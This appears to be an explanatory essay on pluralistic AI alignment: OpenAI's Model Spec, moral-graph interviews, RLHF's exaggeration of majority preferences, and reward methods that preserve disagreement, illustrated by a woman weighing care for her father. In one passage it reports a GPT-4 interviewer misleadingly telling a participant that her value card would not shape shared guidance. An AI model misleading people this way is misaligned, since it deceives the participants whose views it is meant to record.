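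Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values. Human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves, which suggests leaving the decision to the woman. Care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social norms, so the model would also consider her father and perhaps the expectation that a daughter should stay. It isn't obvious which norms are relevant to someone who may soon move to another country.

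The Spec settles many conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) put root rules, which nobody could override, at the top. Instructions from OpenAI came next, followed by those from the developer of an application, those from the user, and finally guidelines that context alone was enough to override. The 2026 update revised this chain of command. If the woman says that she puts duty to parents first, her instruction outranks a default and the model can advise her on that basis. If she says nothing about her values, the ranking is less useful, because two defaults at the same level can conflict.

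The 2025 version also limited how far the model could vary between countries. In products such as ChatGPT, local adaptation could change only the guidelines, except where the law required more. Guidelines cover matters such as tone, and the rules on truthfulness and objectivity rank above them. A national charter could therefore make the model more formal with older people. But a charter that required the model to present filial duty as the only defensible view would probably conflict with the rules on objectivity, even though an individual user could ask for advice from that viewpoint.

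OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models often work where no single moral answer would satisfy everyone, and that greater intelligence won't settle the trade-offs. It says the Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". For example, the Spec resolves a conflict between honesty and warmth by asking for politeness but ruling out white lies that would work against the user's interests. A rule that selects for agreement tends to remove this kind of priority between values. However, OpenAI's staff write and approve the Spec, so its precision comes partly from giving the public less control.

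Chalkidis reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that the companies rarely explained how to rank conflicting objectives. It was often unclear who had chosen the objectives.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also compared the Spec with public opinion. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Participants ranked answers rather than voting on rules. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each one and explained their choices. Three of the four answers represented different opinions about how best to respond, which reduces the risk that all four share one outlook.

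A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret because the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's even without the Spec. Ranking the answers again without the Spec would show how much it contributes. The average could also hide differences between countries. If the model's rankings matched Americans' 90% of the time and everyone else's 75% of the time, the overall figure would still be 80%. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left cultural divides for future research.

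Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally and adopted in part. It kept its restrictions on tailored political content because of the risk of mass persuasion, and postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had a fair reason to be cautious, since participants had judged individual answers without weighing wider social effects. But the company made the final decisions and was least likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. It also didn't ask participants whether the proposed wording matched what they meant.

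### Specifying cases

People can judge a concrete answer even if they interpret a principle differently. Huang and colleagues suggest asking participants to judge particular cases. OpenAI compares parts of its Spec to case law, which fills the gaps in a constitution. The Spec includes short examples that usually pair an acceptable answer with a violation. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, and the violation demands an ethical justification first.

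An entry for the woman's question might look like this:

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Should I turn down a job abroad to look after my father?" |
| Acceptable | Sets out the positions people around her consider defensible, and asks what her father wants |
| Violation | "A good daughter would stay" |
| Violation | "You don't owe him anything" |
| Reason | The model may report what others expect of her but shouldn't present it as her duty |

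Without the reason, a model could learn the wrong lesson, such as always ending with a question. The reason also explains how autonomy and local norms fit together, which the public constitution didn't do.

The right answer might depend on whether her father has dementia, whether he wants her to go, whether a sibling can help, whether she can afford care and whether the job is temporary. These five yes-or-no facts produce 32 versions of the case, or 320 across ten countries. Ten judgements on each would cost only $1,600 at 50 cents apiece. The harder problem is deciding what counts as the ruling when those judgements split six to four. Klingefjord and colleagues also object that adding case law to a constitution requires someone to decide beforehand who the experts are. For this case they could be carers, elderly parents or people who left home.

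Cases can also be too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult situations. Public input could make this worse if developers kept only the rulings that every group accepted, because those would mostly concern easy cases.

### Whether readers interpret a principle alike

Cases could also show whether people in different cultures understand a principle the same way. The principle "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy" doesn't specify whose autonomy. One reader may think of the woman's freedom to leave, another of her father's wish to stay in his own home, and a third of the family's right to decide without outside advice.

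To find out, researchers could ask people in two countries whether they endorse the sentence, then show them the same four answers to her question and ask which one follows it best. Suppose 90% of people in each country endorse the sentence, but 80% in the first country and 30% in the second choose the answer that leaves the decision to her. The two countries would then agree mostly on the principle's wording rather than on how to apply it.

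This would resemble a test of measurement invariance, with the principle in place of a questionnaire item. OpenAI's project wasn't designed to do this, since its participants ranked answers by their own preferences and a language model interpreted the Spec. The company acknowledges that people could read some of the Spec's sentences differently and so rank answers differently, and it wants future research to examine whether particular readings go with particular perspectives. If they do, a developer could rewrite the principle, or keep it and attach different cases for each country.

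## Building a moral graph from interviews

Two people can endorse the same phrase, such as "duty to parents", and mean different things by it. A developer can discover the difference by writing the principle first and testing how people apply it. Klingefjord and colleagues instead ask people what they mean before writing anything down. In their method, a chatbot interviews people about what matters to them in a particular case and turns their answers into short descriptions of values. Other participants then judge which values are wiser, and these judgements are recorded as links between values in a moral graph.

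### Why the authors don't count votes

One of their six criteria for a target is that the values should get wiser as more people take part, which they call scalability. They think voting fails this test because it pulls the result towards average opinion.

They also argue that averaging discards useful information. People live in different circumstances, so a value that suits one person may not suit another, and people revise their values as they learn. The authors would rather imitate Wikipedia, where many people work on one shared structure, than an election. To do this, they need an account of how two values fit together, which they take from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Two values may belong to different contexts, one may correct an omission in the other, or a third may show how to balance them, for instance by explaining when honesty should come before tact.

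### From an interview to a values card

In this method, attentional policies are the things a person looks out for when making a choice that matters to them. The method keeps the policies that the person sees as part of living well and drops those that are only a means to something else. A value is a set of the remaining policies that people often use together in one kind of choice. By this definition, "honesty" is several values, because one honest person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are.

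GPT-4 conducted the interviews. Participants picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what it should consider when answering. If they replied with a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so. Each time, it brought the conversation back to what that person had paid attention to.

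Suppose a participant considers the woman's question and writes, "A daughter doesn't leave her father." Asked for a story, she describes the evenings she spent with her grandmother. The chatbot might produce this values card:

> Being There for Him
>
> The model should help the user be close to a parent who needs them.
>
> - MOMENTS when he wants company more than practical help
> - SIGNS that he is hiding how hard things have become
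> - CHANCES to return the patience he once showed her
> - THE EASE of time together that nobody has to hurry

The card gives a judge more guidance than the word "family" does, and an answer that merely compared care homes would rate poorly against it. But the card doesn't determine what she should do, since a model could follow it while helping her plan long visits from abroad.

Before showing a participant a new card, the software looks for an existing one with the same meaning and offers that instead. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

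The published transcript shows how a participant's objection can get lost in the interview. A participant who opened with "Do what Jesus would want you to do" received a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was about her interactions and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. This was misleading because the trial was building a shared target. She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and submitted the value.

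The top value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses the user's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a move away from ideology. A believer could object that she made a claim about what God commands and the process turned it into one about personal conscience, which is a different religious view. The woman's compatriots might object in the same way if they think obeying a parent is good in itself, since the interviewer keeps asking what the obedience is for.

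### From a story to a ranking

The links between value cards come from short first-person stories that GPT-4 writes. It first looks for pairs of cards where one could plausibly be a wiser version of the other in some context, such as "When advising someone in distress". It then identifies what both values were really about, what a person would learn by moving from one to the other, and how what they pay attention to would change, and bases the story on this. In one story, someone worn out by self-discipline discovers a love of astronomy and concludes that curiosity takes people further.

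Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The authors count a new value as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value makes clear what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. A person who moved from igniting a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family would only have shifted focus. The authors acknowledge that they can't guarantee participants used the word "wiser" in this sense.

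*OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an earlier account of the trial from the authors' own organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, explains how the researchers decided which links to keep. People could judge a change to be a gain in wisdom, a loss, or a move to an unrelated concern, or say they were unsure. The researchers dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the votes were too scattered.

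They then ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for web pages. Each value passes its score along its links to the values that people judged wiser:

score of v = (1 − d)/N + d × (sum of the shares that v receives)

Here N is the number of values and d, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. A value with several outgoing links splits its score equally among them, and one with none spreads its score over the whole graph. Suppose 30 people judge "Being There for Him" wiser than "Repaying Care", and 12 people judge "Deciding Together" wiser than "Being There for Him". "Deciding Together" also involves attending to what the father wants.

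| Value | Votes as the wiser value | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying Care | 0 | 0.18 |
| Being There for Him | 30 | 0.34 |
| Deciding Together | 12 | 0.47 |

Counting votes would put "Being There for Him" first. PageRank puts "Deciding Together" first because people preferred it to a value that was itself preferred to another. The paper compares this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals, rather than voting on the candidates.

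Once both links exist, the calculation does not use the vote counts of 30 and 12, so the scores would be the same if 300 people had voted for the first link. Adding a value can also produce a strange winner. If people judge a fourth value, "Sharing the Load", wiser than "Being There for Him" as well, the scores become 0.29 for "Being There for Him" and 0.28 for each of the two values above it. A developer who simply took the top score would train on a value that participants had judged less wise than two others. Checking the direct links before choosing a winner would catch this.

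PageRank also depends on the judgements being transitive. If "Deciding Together" improves on "Being There for Him", and "Being There for Him" improves on "Repaying Care", then "Deciding Together" should improve on "Repaying Care". Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold over one step but needs more research.

### The trial with 500 Americans

OpenAI funded the trial. The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took 15 minutes to finish. The three questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose 10-year-old son wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the Capitol rioters had used on 6 January 2021. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

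In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the others. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought the placement was fair. For comparison, they ran two exercises with 300 people each on Polis, the voting platform behind Collective Constitutional AI. The interviews scored higher than Polis on every relevant survey question.

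These results reflect well on the experience of taking part. They are weaker evidence about the graph, because people probably enjoy a patient conversation about themselves more than voting on strangers' statements, whatever the outcome. The 89% saw only two neighbouring values. An appendix also describes the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning one ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim than finding one's own position fair. Nobody had used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

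In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations. As the graph gained links, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the graph can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance.

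But this result covers only one value on one question. About 47 of the 60 conversations led to other values, and it doesn't show whether those rose too. A fairer test on the woman's question would identify carers and people who had moved abroad before the ranking began, then compare how all their values ranked with how everyone else's did.

### What the "wiser" votes record

The links are still pairwise judgements. As in best–worst scaling, people compare values instead of answers, and here they also see a stated context and a reason. But participants in the trial could still form a preference on the spot, and they didn't judge the same link again later.

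Each link also received few votes. Five hundred people reading three stories each could cast 1,500 votes, or 15 per link on average. If 12 of 15 people agree, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

A more serious worry is that everyone who votes on a link reads a GPT-4 story that supports it, so any persuasive effect pushes them all the same way instead of averaging out. In the earlier account, 71 possible links had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. That could mean that Americans largely agree about wisdom, or that GPT-4 writes convincing stories. One test would be to give half the participants a story in which the person moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also said that the person had become wiser, we could learn little about either value from the votes.

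Two recent experiments suggest that the worry is reasonable. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a model that argued either from rules or from consequences. People moved towards the approach their model used. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

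Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. When it argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. One weakness of the design is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is also how extreme ratings tend to move by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is better evidence because it avoids the problem by randomly assigning people to opposing models.

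Neither experiment used transition stories. A short story about a fictional person may well persuade people less than a long conversation does, or more if they don't notice that the story is meant to make a point.

Klingefjord and colleagues offer a partial defence of the stories. In deliberative democracy, people are supposed to learn from each other before they vote, and the stories show participants the moral reasoning behind a change of values. This defence has some merit, since people may vote better after hearing a reason. But the reasoning comes from GPT-4 rather than another participant, and people hear the case for only one direction. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the method is open to model bias and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the stories with real changes of mind from users' conversations.

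The graph also has too few links to provide strong evidence of consistency. The researchers found only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the last. But 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and the graph's 100 links cover fewer than 3% of them, so there were few chances for a contradiction to appear.

### Whether the values carry over to other questions and cultures

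To test whether the values generalised, the researchers showed each participant six cards, some from the question they had chosen and some from the other two, and asked which ones it would be wise to apply. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the cards from the other two.

The paper presents this as evidence that the cards work beyond the case that produced them. But participants would give the same result if they didn't much care which cards they picked, or if they chose two or three pleasant-sounding ones out of six. The software had also selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which removed many of the cards that people would have rejected. Including a few cards that clearly didn't fit the question would show whether participants were discriminating at all.

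Taken at face value, the result also seems to conflict with the paper's claim that values are highly contextual. If a card about abortion suits a question about homework just as well, it isn't obvious how much the graph's contexts add.

The Meaning Alignment Institute wants a single model that people all over the world would consider wise. It suspects that much disagreement about values is an illusion. The World Values Survey, for example, asks whether people think we rely too much on science and too little on faith, but not what they hope faith or science will protect. Their underlying reasons might be more alike than their answers. As evidence, the institute cites cases where a Republican and a Democrat started from different values and both judged a third one wiser. With 500 participants, some such cases would probably turn up even if the parties disagreed a good deal. The share of links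 on which most Republicans and most Democrats agreed would be more informative.

Convergence between American parties can't show convergence between cultures, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how the process would work in countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. In one of their clearest links, participants judged it wiser for a parent to ignite a child's curiosity than to instil discipline. The Inglehart–Welzel map distinguishes countries partly by a similar contrast, between teaching children independence and teaching them obedience, so the link may not hold in other countries. Zhang and colleagues also found that most language models lean towards secular and self-expressive answers, so a model may be better at writing a moving story in one direction than in the other. A developer could collect interviews and human-written stories separately in each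 country, build a graph for each, and count how many shared links point the same way.

Some of the American judgements apply directly to the woman's question. Participants thought it better to help users find mentors or explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and better still to help them think critically about those viewpoints. A model that only set out the defensible positions would fall short of this standard.

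There may be no third value that satisfies both the woman and her father if she wants to go and he wants her to stay. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot resolve some conflicts of this kind. It suggests leaving links between the conflicting values out of the graph, or using separate personalised models or a vote.

### Later work by the same team

The 2024 paper includes a conversation between one of its authors and GPT-4 about a child who refuses his medication. GPT-4 looks up relevant cards before each reply, but the team did not train a model for the paper. They had already announced plans for a worldwide run with 100 cases instead of three, and according to the paper they were training a model on a larger graph.

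In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the follow-up, Klingefjord described a different source of data, examples that a language model would generate according to the team's theory of values. The team would train an open model on these examples and publish a paper. He warned that a graph might need to be bigger than expected to improve on existing methods.

The open model appeared in 2024. According to its documentation page, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the developers started from a small Llama model and a set of harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. They used a chain of prompts to identify what deserved attention in each situation and to write an answer based on it. The trained model labels parts of its replies with the situation and the consideration behind them.

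This shows that a model can learn the format of a values card. It doesn't test the moral graph, because the considerations came from a language model and not from participants, so nobody had voted on them. The model also generates the labels as part of its text, so a label naming "feelings of being fully alive" doesn't prove that this consideration shaped the sentence it marks. According to the page, no paper accompanies the model.

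### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which shares several authors with the moral graph paper, places the method in a larger programme. It describes problems with two common ways of representing values. Preference orderings can include anything that affects a choice, even addiction and social pressure. Free text, such as a constitution, does not limit what counts as a value or how values relate to one another. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could support giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. The paper instead proposes a "thick" model of value, which has rules about what a value or norm is but leaves open which ones people should hold. It compares these rules to a grammar, which constrains sentences without deciding what anyone says.

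They describe four ways to add this structure, which the woman's question can illustrate:

| Structure | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Restrict the topic or format | "Being There for Him" counts as a value, but "earn more" doesn't until someone explains what the money is for |
| Require a link to real practice | "Daughters stay" counts as a local norm only if people there accept it and live by it |
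| Test its origin or purpose | The norm has to help people live together, or be one they could justify to each other |
| Require an improvement | "Deciding Together" has to keep what mattered in "Being There for Him" and repair an omission |

A developer who had this information could distinguish a woman who stays because of love from one who stays because she fears gossip, although both make the same choice. With a record of why staying mattered, a model could also reason about what would change if her brother came home.

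The comparison with grammar slightly understates the judgement involved. Someone has to decide which purposes are good enough and which changes count as improvements, and people disagree about both. Traditionalists, for example, may not accept that a norm needs a justification that every daughter could endorse. Values cards are also written in ordinary text, so a language model has to interpret "signs that he is hiding how hard things have become" much as it has to interpret a constitutional principle. The card is more specific, but it is still far from allowing the formal verification that the paper criticises plain text for lacking.

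The programme covers five applications:

- assistants that help users clarify their values
- agents that learn social norms
- AI negotiators that look for deals good for both sides
- market intermediaries that pay companies according to how well their customers' lives go
- AI representatives that let democracies respond as fast as AI systems act

The moral graph trial is the main demonstration with people. In some other work, simulated agents learn norms by watching how others behave in games. The rest consists largely of proposals, and the authors call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They list as an open question whether moral graphs can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations.

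## Training a model on a plural target

The standard method of training a model on a specification can remove the disagreement that the specification records.

Suppose raters compare the two answers to the woman's question, and 60% of them choose Answer A (stay) with probability 0.9 while the other 40% choose it with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49. It would learn the same gap if every rater chose A 62% of the time, so we can't tell from the gap whether two groups hold opposite views or everybody leans slightly towards A.

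### How a 62% preference becomes a 99% answer

The optimisation step then exaggerates the gap. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that when two answers compete, the ideal result of RLHF gives each one a probability proportional to

(starting model's probability) × (share of choices it wins)^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. At β = 0.1 the share is raised to the tenth power. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds become (0.62 / 0.38)^10, or about 134 to 1, and the trained model gives Answer A about 99% of the time. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so this is the mild end of the range. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, has the same ideal result.

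Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because it also keeps the model closer to its starting point. At β = 1 the shares are no longer exaggerated, but a model that began by giving Answer A 1% of the time would still give it only 1.6% of the time after training. In the extreme case, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls "preference collapse", an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever raters prefer. Since most models start out favouring secular and self-expressive answers, traditional answers seem the most likely to be underrepresented.

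Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into a part with weight α, which rewards variety, and a part with weight β, which penalises answers that are unlikely under the starting model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model that began at 1% would give Answer A about 51% of the time. They found that quality fell as α rose, and that a setting between the usual one and α = 1 worked best. One possible reason is that raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in the dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably error, which exaggerating the majority view would cancel. Whether exaggeration helps therefore depends on how much of the disagreement is error.

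### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. It proves that a reward model trained on judgements affected by hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by its average probability of beating the other candidates.

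This rule can give odd results. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer A to B and the other 40% always prefer B. The developer then adds B2, a clumsier version of B. Everyone prefers B to B2, but the second group still prefers B2 to A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against B2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B2 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

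The reward model would now score B highest, although most raters prefer A to B. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, which doesn't happen in real projects, but it shows how the choice of candidates can decide the winner. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under Borda count.

Borda count also ignores how much people care. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the model learns to leave it out. The loss to the few who need the money is much larger than the gain to everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Preference training does recover the right order if hidden context adds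 the same kind of random noise to every answer. That condition is unlikely to hold for the woman's question, since "stay" and "go" will divide people more than a list of options does.

Their partial remedy gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two parts separately. The method could therefore detect that the scores depended on something missing from the text, but could not identify it. Ranking answers by the low end of their range also made the reward model safer. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving). The best version that ranked by the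 low end did so for 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. For the woman's question, ranking this way would favour answers that few people hate.

### What comparisons can identify

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. The data show how often raters prefer one answer to another for a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce those rates only if they are consistent with a single score for each answer, and the rates in the table above are not. B always beats B2 and A usually beats B, so single scores would imply that A almost always beats B2, but A does so only 60% of the time. In such cases, training finds the closest rates that the formula can express, giving more weight to the pairs that appear most often.

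*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three quantities for each question: the average lean, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of responses that express no strict preference. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the average lean, so the other two remain unknown even when the rates are known perfectly.

Asking the same people again reveals the second quantity:

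lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two raters disagree − rate at which one rater contradicts herself)

In the opening example, two raters disagree 47% of the time and one rater contradicts herself 24% of the time, so lasting disagreement is about 0.47. If every rater chose A 62% of the time, both rates would be 47% and lasting disagreement would be zero. A developer would want to preserve both views in the first case and average out the noise in the second. Letting raters abstain reveals the third quantity, and a high value suggests that the question needs improving.

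Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data. Their guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs to classify a single question with 95% confidence when the quantities lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. Such guarantees usually overstate the number needed, and 64 or fewer repeated pairs per question were enough in their simulations. Memory is a more practical worry, since a rater who recalls her first answer and repeats it will look more decided than she is.

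Response times and three-way comparisons can help too. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times make it possible to estimate the population's average preference if all raters are equally cautious before answering. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) recommends asking raters to pick the best of three answers, because pairwise choices can't show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another.

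### Keeping comparisons but using several reward models

A developer who already has comparisons might prefer to keep them and give up the single reward. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models, each with a weight, and judge the set by its calibration error:

error = average of (weighted share of reward models that prefer the first answer − share of annotators who do)²

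The set is pairwise calibrated if this error is zero. For a 60–40 split on the woman's question, two reward models would achieve this: one that scores A higher, with a weight of 0.6, and one that scores B higher, with a weight of 0.4. A single model that always scored the majority's choice higher would have an error of 0.4² = 0.16. The developer then uses each reward model to train a separate language model. The developer can show the user every model's answer (Overton pluralism), let her choose a viewpoint (steerable pluralism), or pick a model at random according to the weights (distributional pluralism).

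This approach doesn't require annotators' identities or demographic groups. Halpern and colleagues argue that groups explain only part of the disagreement, and that narrow groups provide too little data. They prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the desired accuracy, not the number of annotators. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number needed. The proof guarantees that a good small set exists, but finding a perfect one is computationally intractable in general. Instead, they train the first reward model on the observed shares, train each new one on the remaining errors, and then adjust the weights.

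In experiments by Halpern and colleagues on four datasets, two to four reward models were often enough to achieve lower error than any single majority-following model could, and the gains tapered off at around six. That is a weak baseline, because an ordinary reward model already reproduces a 60–40 split exactly if it scores one answer 0.41 higher than the other. The advantage of a set should appear only after a language model is trained on it, since training on a single reward would produce one dominant answer. Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 candidate answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train a language model on the set. The largest dataset also used scores from models instead of human annotators.

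The observed shares are imprecise too. Two of the datasets had about four annotators per pair. If the true split is 60–40, the share among four people will typically be off by about 24 percentage points. Unless annotators answer the same question more than once, the method also treats guesses as viewpoints to preserve.

A calibrated set can also contain viewpoints that nobody holds. Suppose 60% of people would tell the woman to stay, and 60% think siblings should share care equally. Anonymous comparisons can't show whether the same people hold both opinions, so the method may combine them in one reward model even if few people do. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true mixture is impossible to recover and aim only for one that matches the data.

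They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without spoiling the calibration too much. This guarantee is of little use on contested questions. The theorem limits extreme models to half of the total weight only if "extreme" means disagreeing with annotators more than three times as often as the best single model does. In one of the datasets the average majority was 63%, so even the best single model would disagree with annotators 37% of the time. Three times that is more than 100%, so no model could count as extreme.

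### Three other targets

Besides pairwise comparisons, researchers have used survey results and rewards that depend on a group or value profile to train models on a plural target. They have also trained separate models for different communities and then combined them.

| Target | Training objective | Data needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of survey answers | Match the model's answer probabilities to a population's answer shares | Survey answers broken down by group | Different groups get the same answer |
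| Reward conditioned on a group or value profile | Predict choices from the answer and a label such as "puts duty first" | Comparisons with the label attached | Changing the label has no effect, or produces a stereotype |
| Combined specialist models | Fit each specialist to one community or value, with no joint objective | Text or judgements from each community | The combined answer covers fewer views than the original model's |

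**Survey distributions.** If pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it, a standard loss is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. It is lowest when the two match, so a 60–40 split trains the model towards 60–40 rather than a larger majority. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) aims to predict the shares for each combination of background traits, including for questions the model hasn't seen in training. The data are fairly limited, though. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) obtains 4,500 human distributions from three large surveys, but they cover only 92 questions. A model might also learn to tick "agree" 60% of the time while giving every user the same advice in prose. *Aligned but Flattened*, described below, is the most informative recent result.

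**Conditional rewards.** Here the score depends on the answer and the group, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B in group g) = σ(r(A, g) − r(B, g))

In the opening example, the gap would be 2.20 for the first group and −1.39 for the second, instead of 0.49 for everyone. Separating the groups avoids pooling their preferences but still exaggerates the majority preference within each group. The second group chooses B 80% of the time, but at β = 0.1 its model would give B 99.9999% of the time. Dividing people by country would suppress minority preferences within each country in the same way.

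A related approach puts the label in the prompt and trains directly on people's answers, without a reward model. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) trained one Llama model this way on value questions from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. The model chose the expected answer 78.5%, 71.5% and 91.6% of the time respectively. But each country had its own questions, so these scores don't show whether the model would answer the same question differently for two countries. Swapping the country labels would test that. As in Ali and colleagues' experiment, keeping all five annotators' votes worked better than training on the majority vote.

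**Specialist models.** In Modular Pluralism, several models trained on different communities comment on a question, and a main model summarises the comments, selects one or combines their answer probabilities. A summary can easily omit what a specialist model contributed. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this system on health questions that involve conflicting values. With six of the seven main models, the system's answer covered fewer of the relevant values than the main model's answer alone. With ChatGPT, for example, coverage fell from 26.7% to 18.1%.

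Their own system replaces the specialists with drafts that each reflect one value. It selects the six most relevant of 31 values, such as tradition or honour, writes a draft for each by shifting the model's internal activations towards that value, and has a main model combine the drafts. Of the five methods tested, it had the highest coverage with five of the seven main models. Adding a value this way doesn't require retraining the language model. However, a draft for honour reflects what the model associates with the word, and the method doesn't require anyone from a community that prizes honour to agree with those associations.

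### PLURAL: survey answers as synthetic comparisons

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, tried to combine the reach of surveys with the format of preference training. They started with the joint file from the Integrated Values Survey's latest completed wave and sorted its questions into 59 groups. They kept the 41 groups about how people should act or what is worth pursuing, and dropped questions about personal practices or the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair.

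They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and group of questions, the process had two stages:

1. A language model read the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. It wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with one reply the person should prefer and one they should reject.
2. A second prompt expanded both replies into the longer style of an AI assistant without changing their positions.

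The result is a set of triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. The team reports about 500,000 triplets, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups and five requests gives 410,000. To reduce the influence of any one model, they chose at random among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2. All the text is in English.

In one request similar to the woman's, someone in Zimbabwe has elderly parents who depend on them to manage the family's land, and asks whether it is acceptable to put caring for the family before military service.

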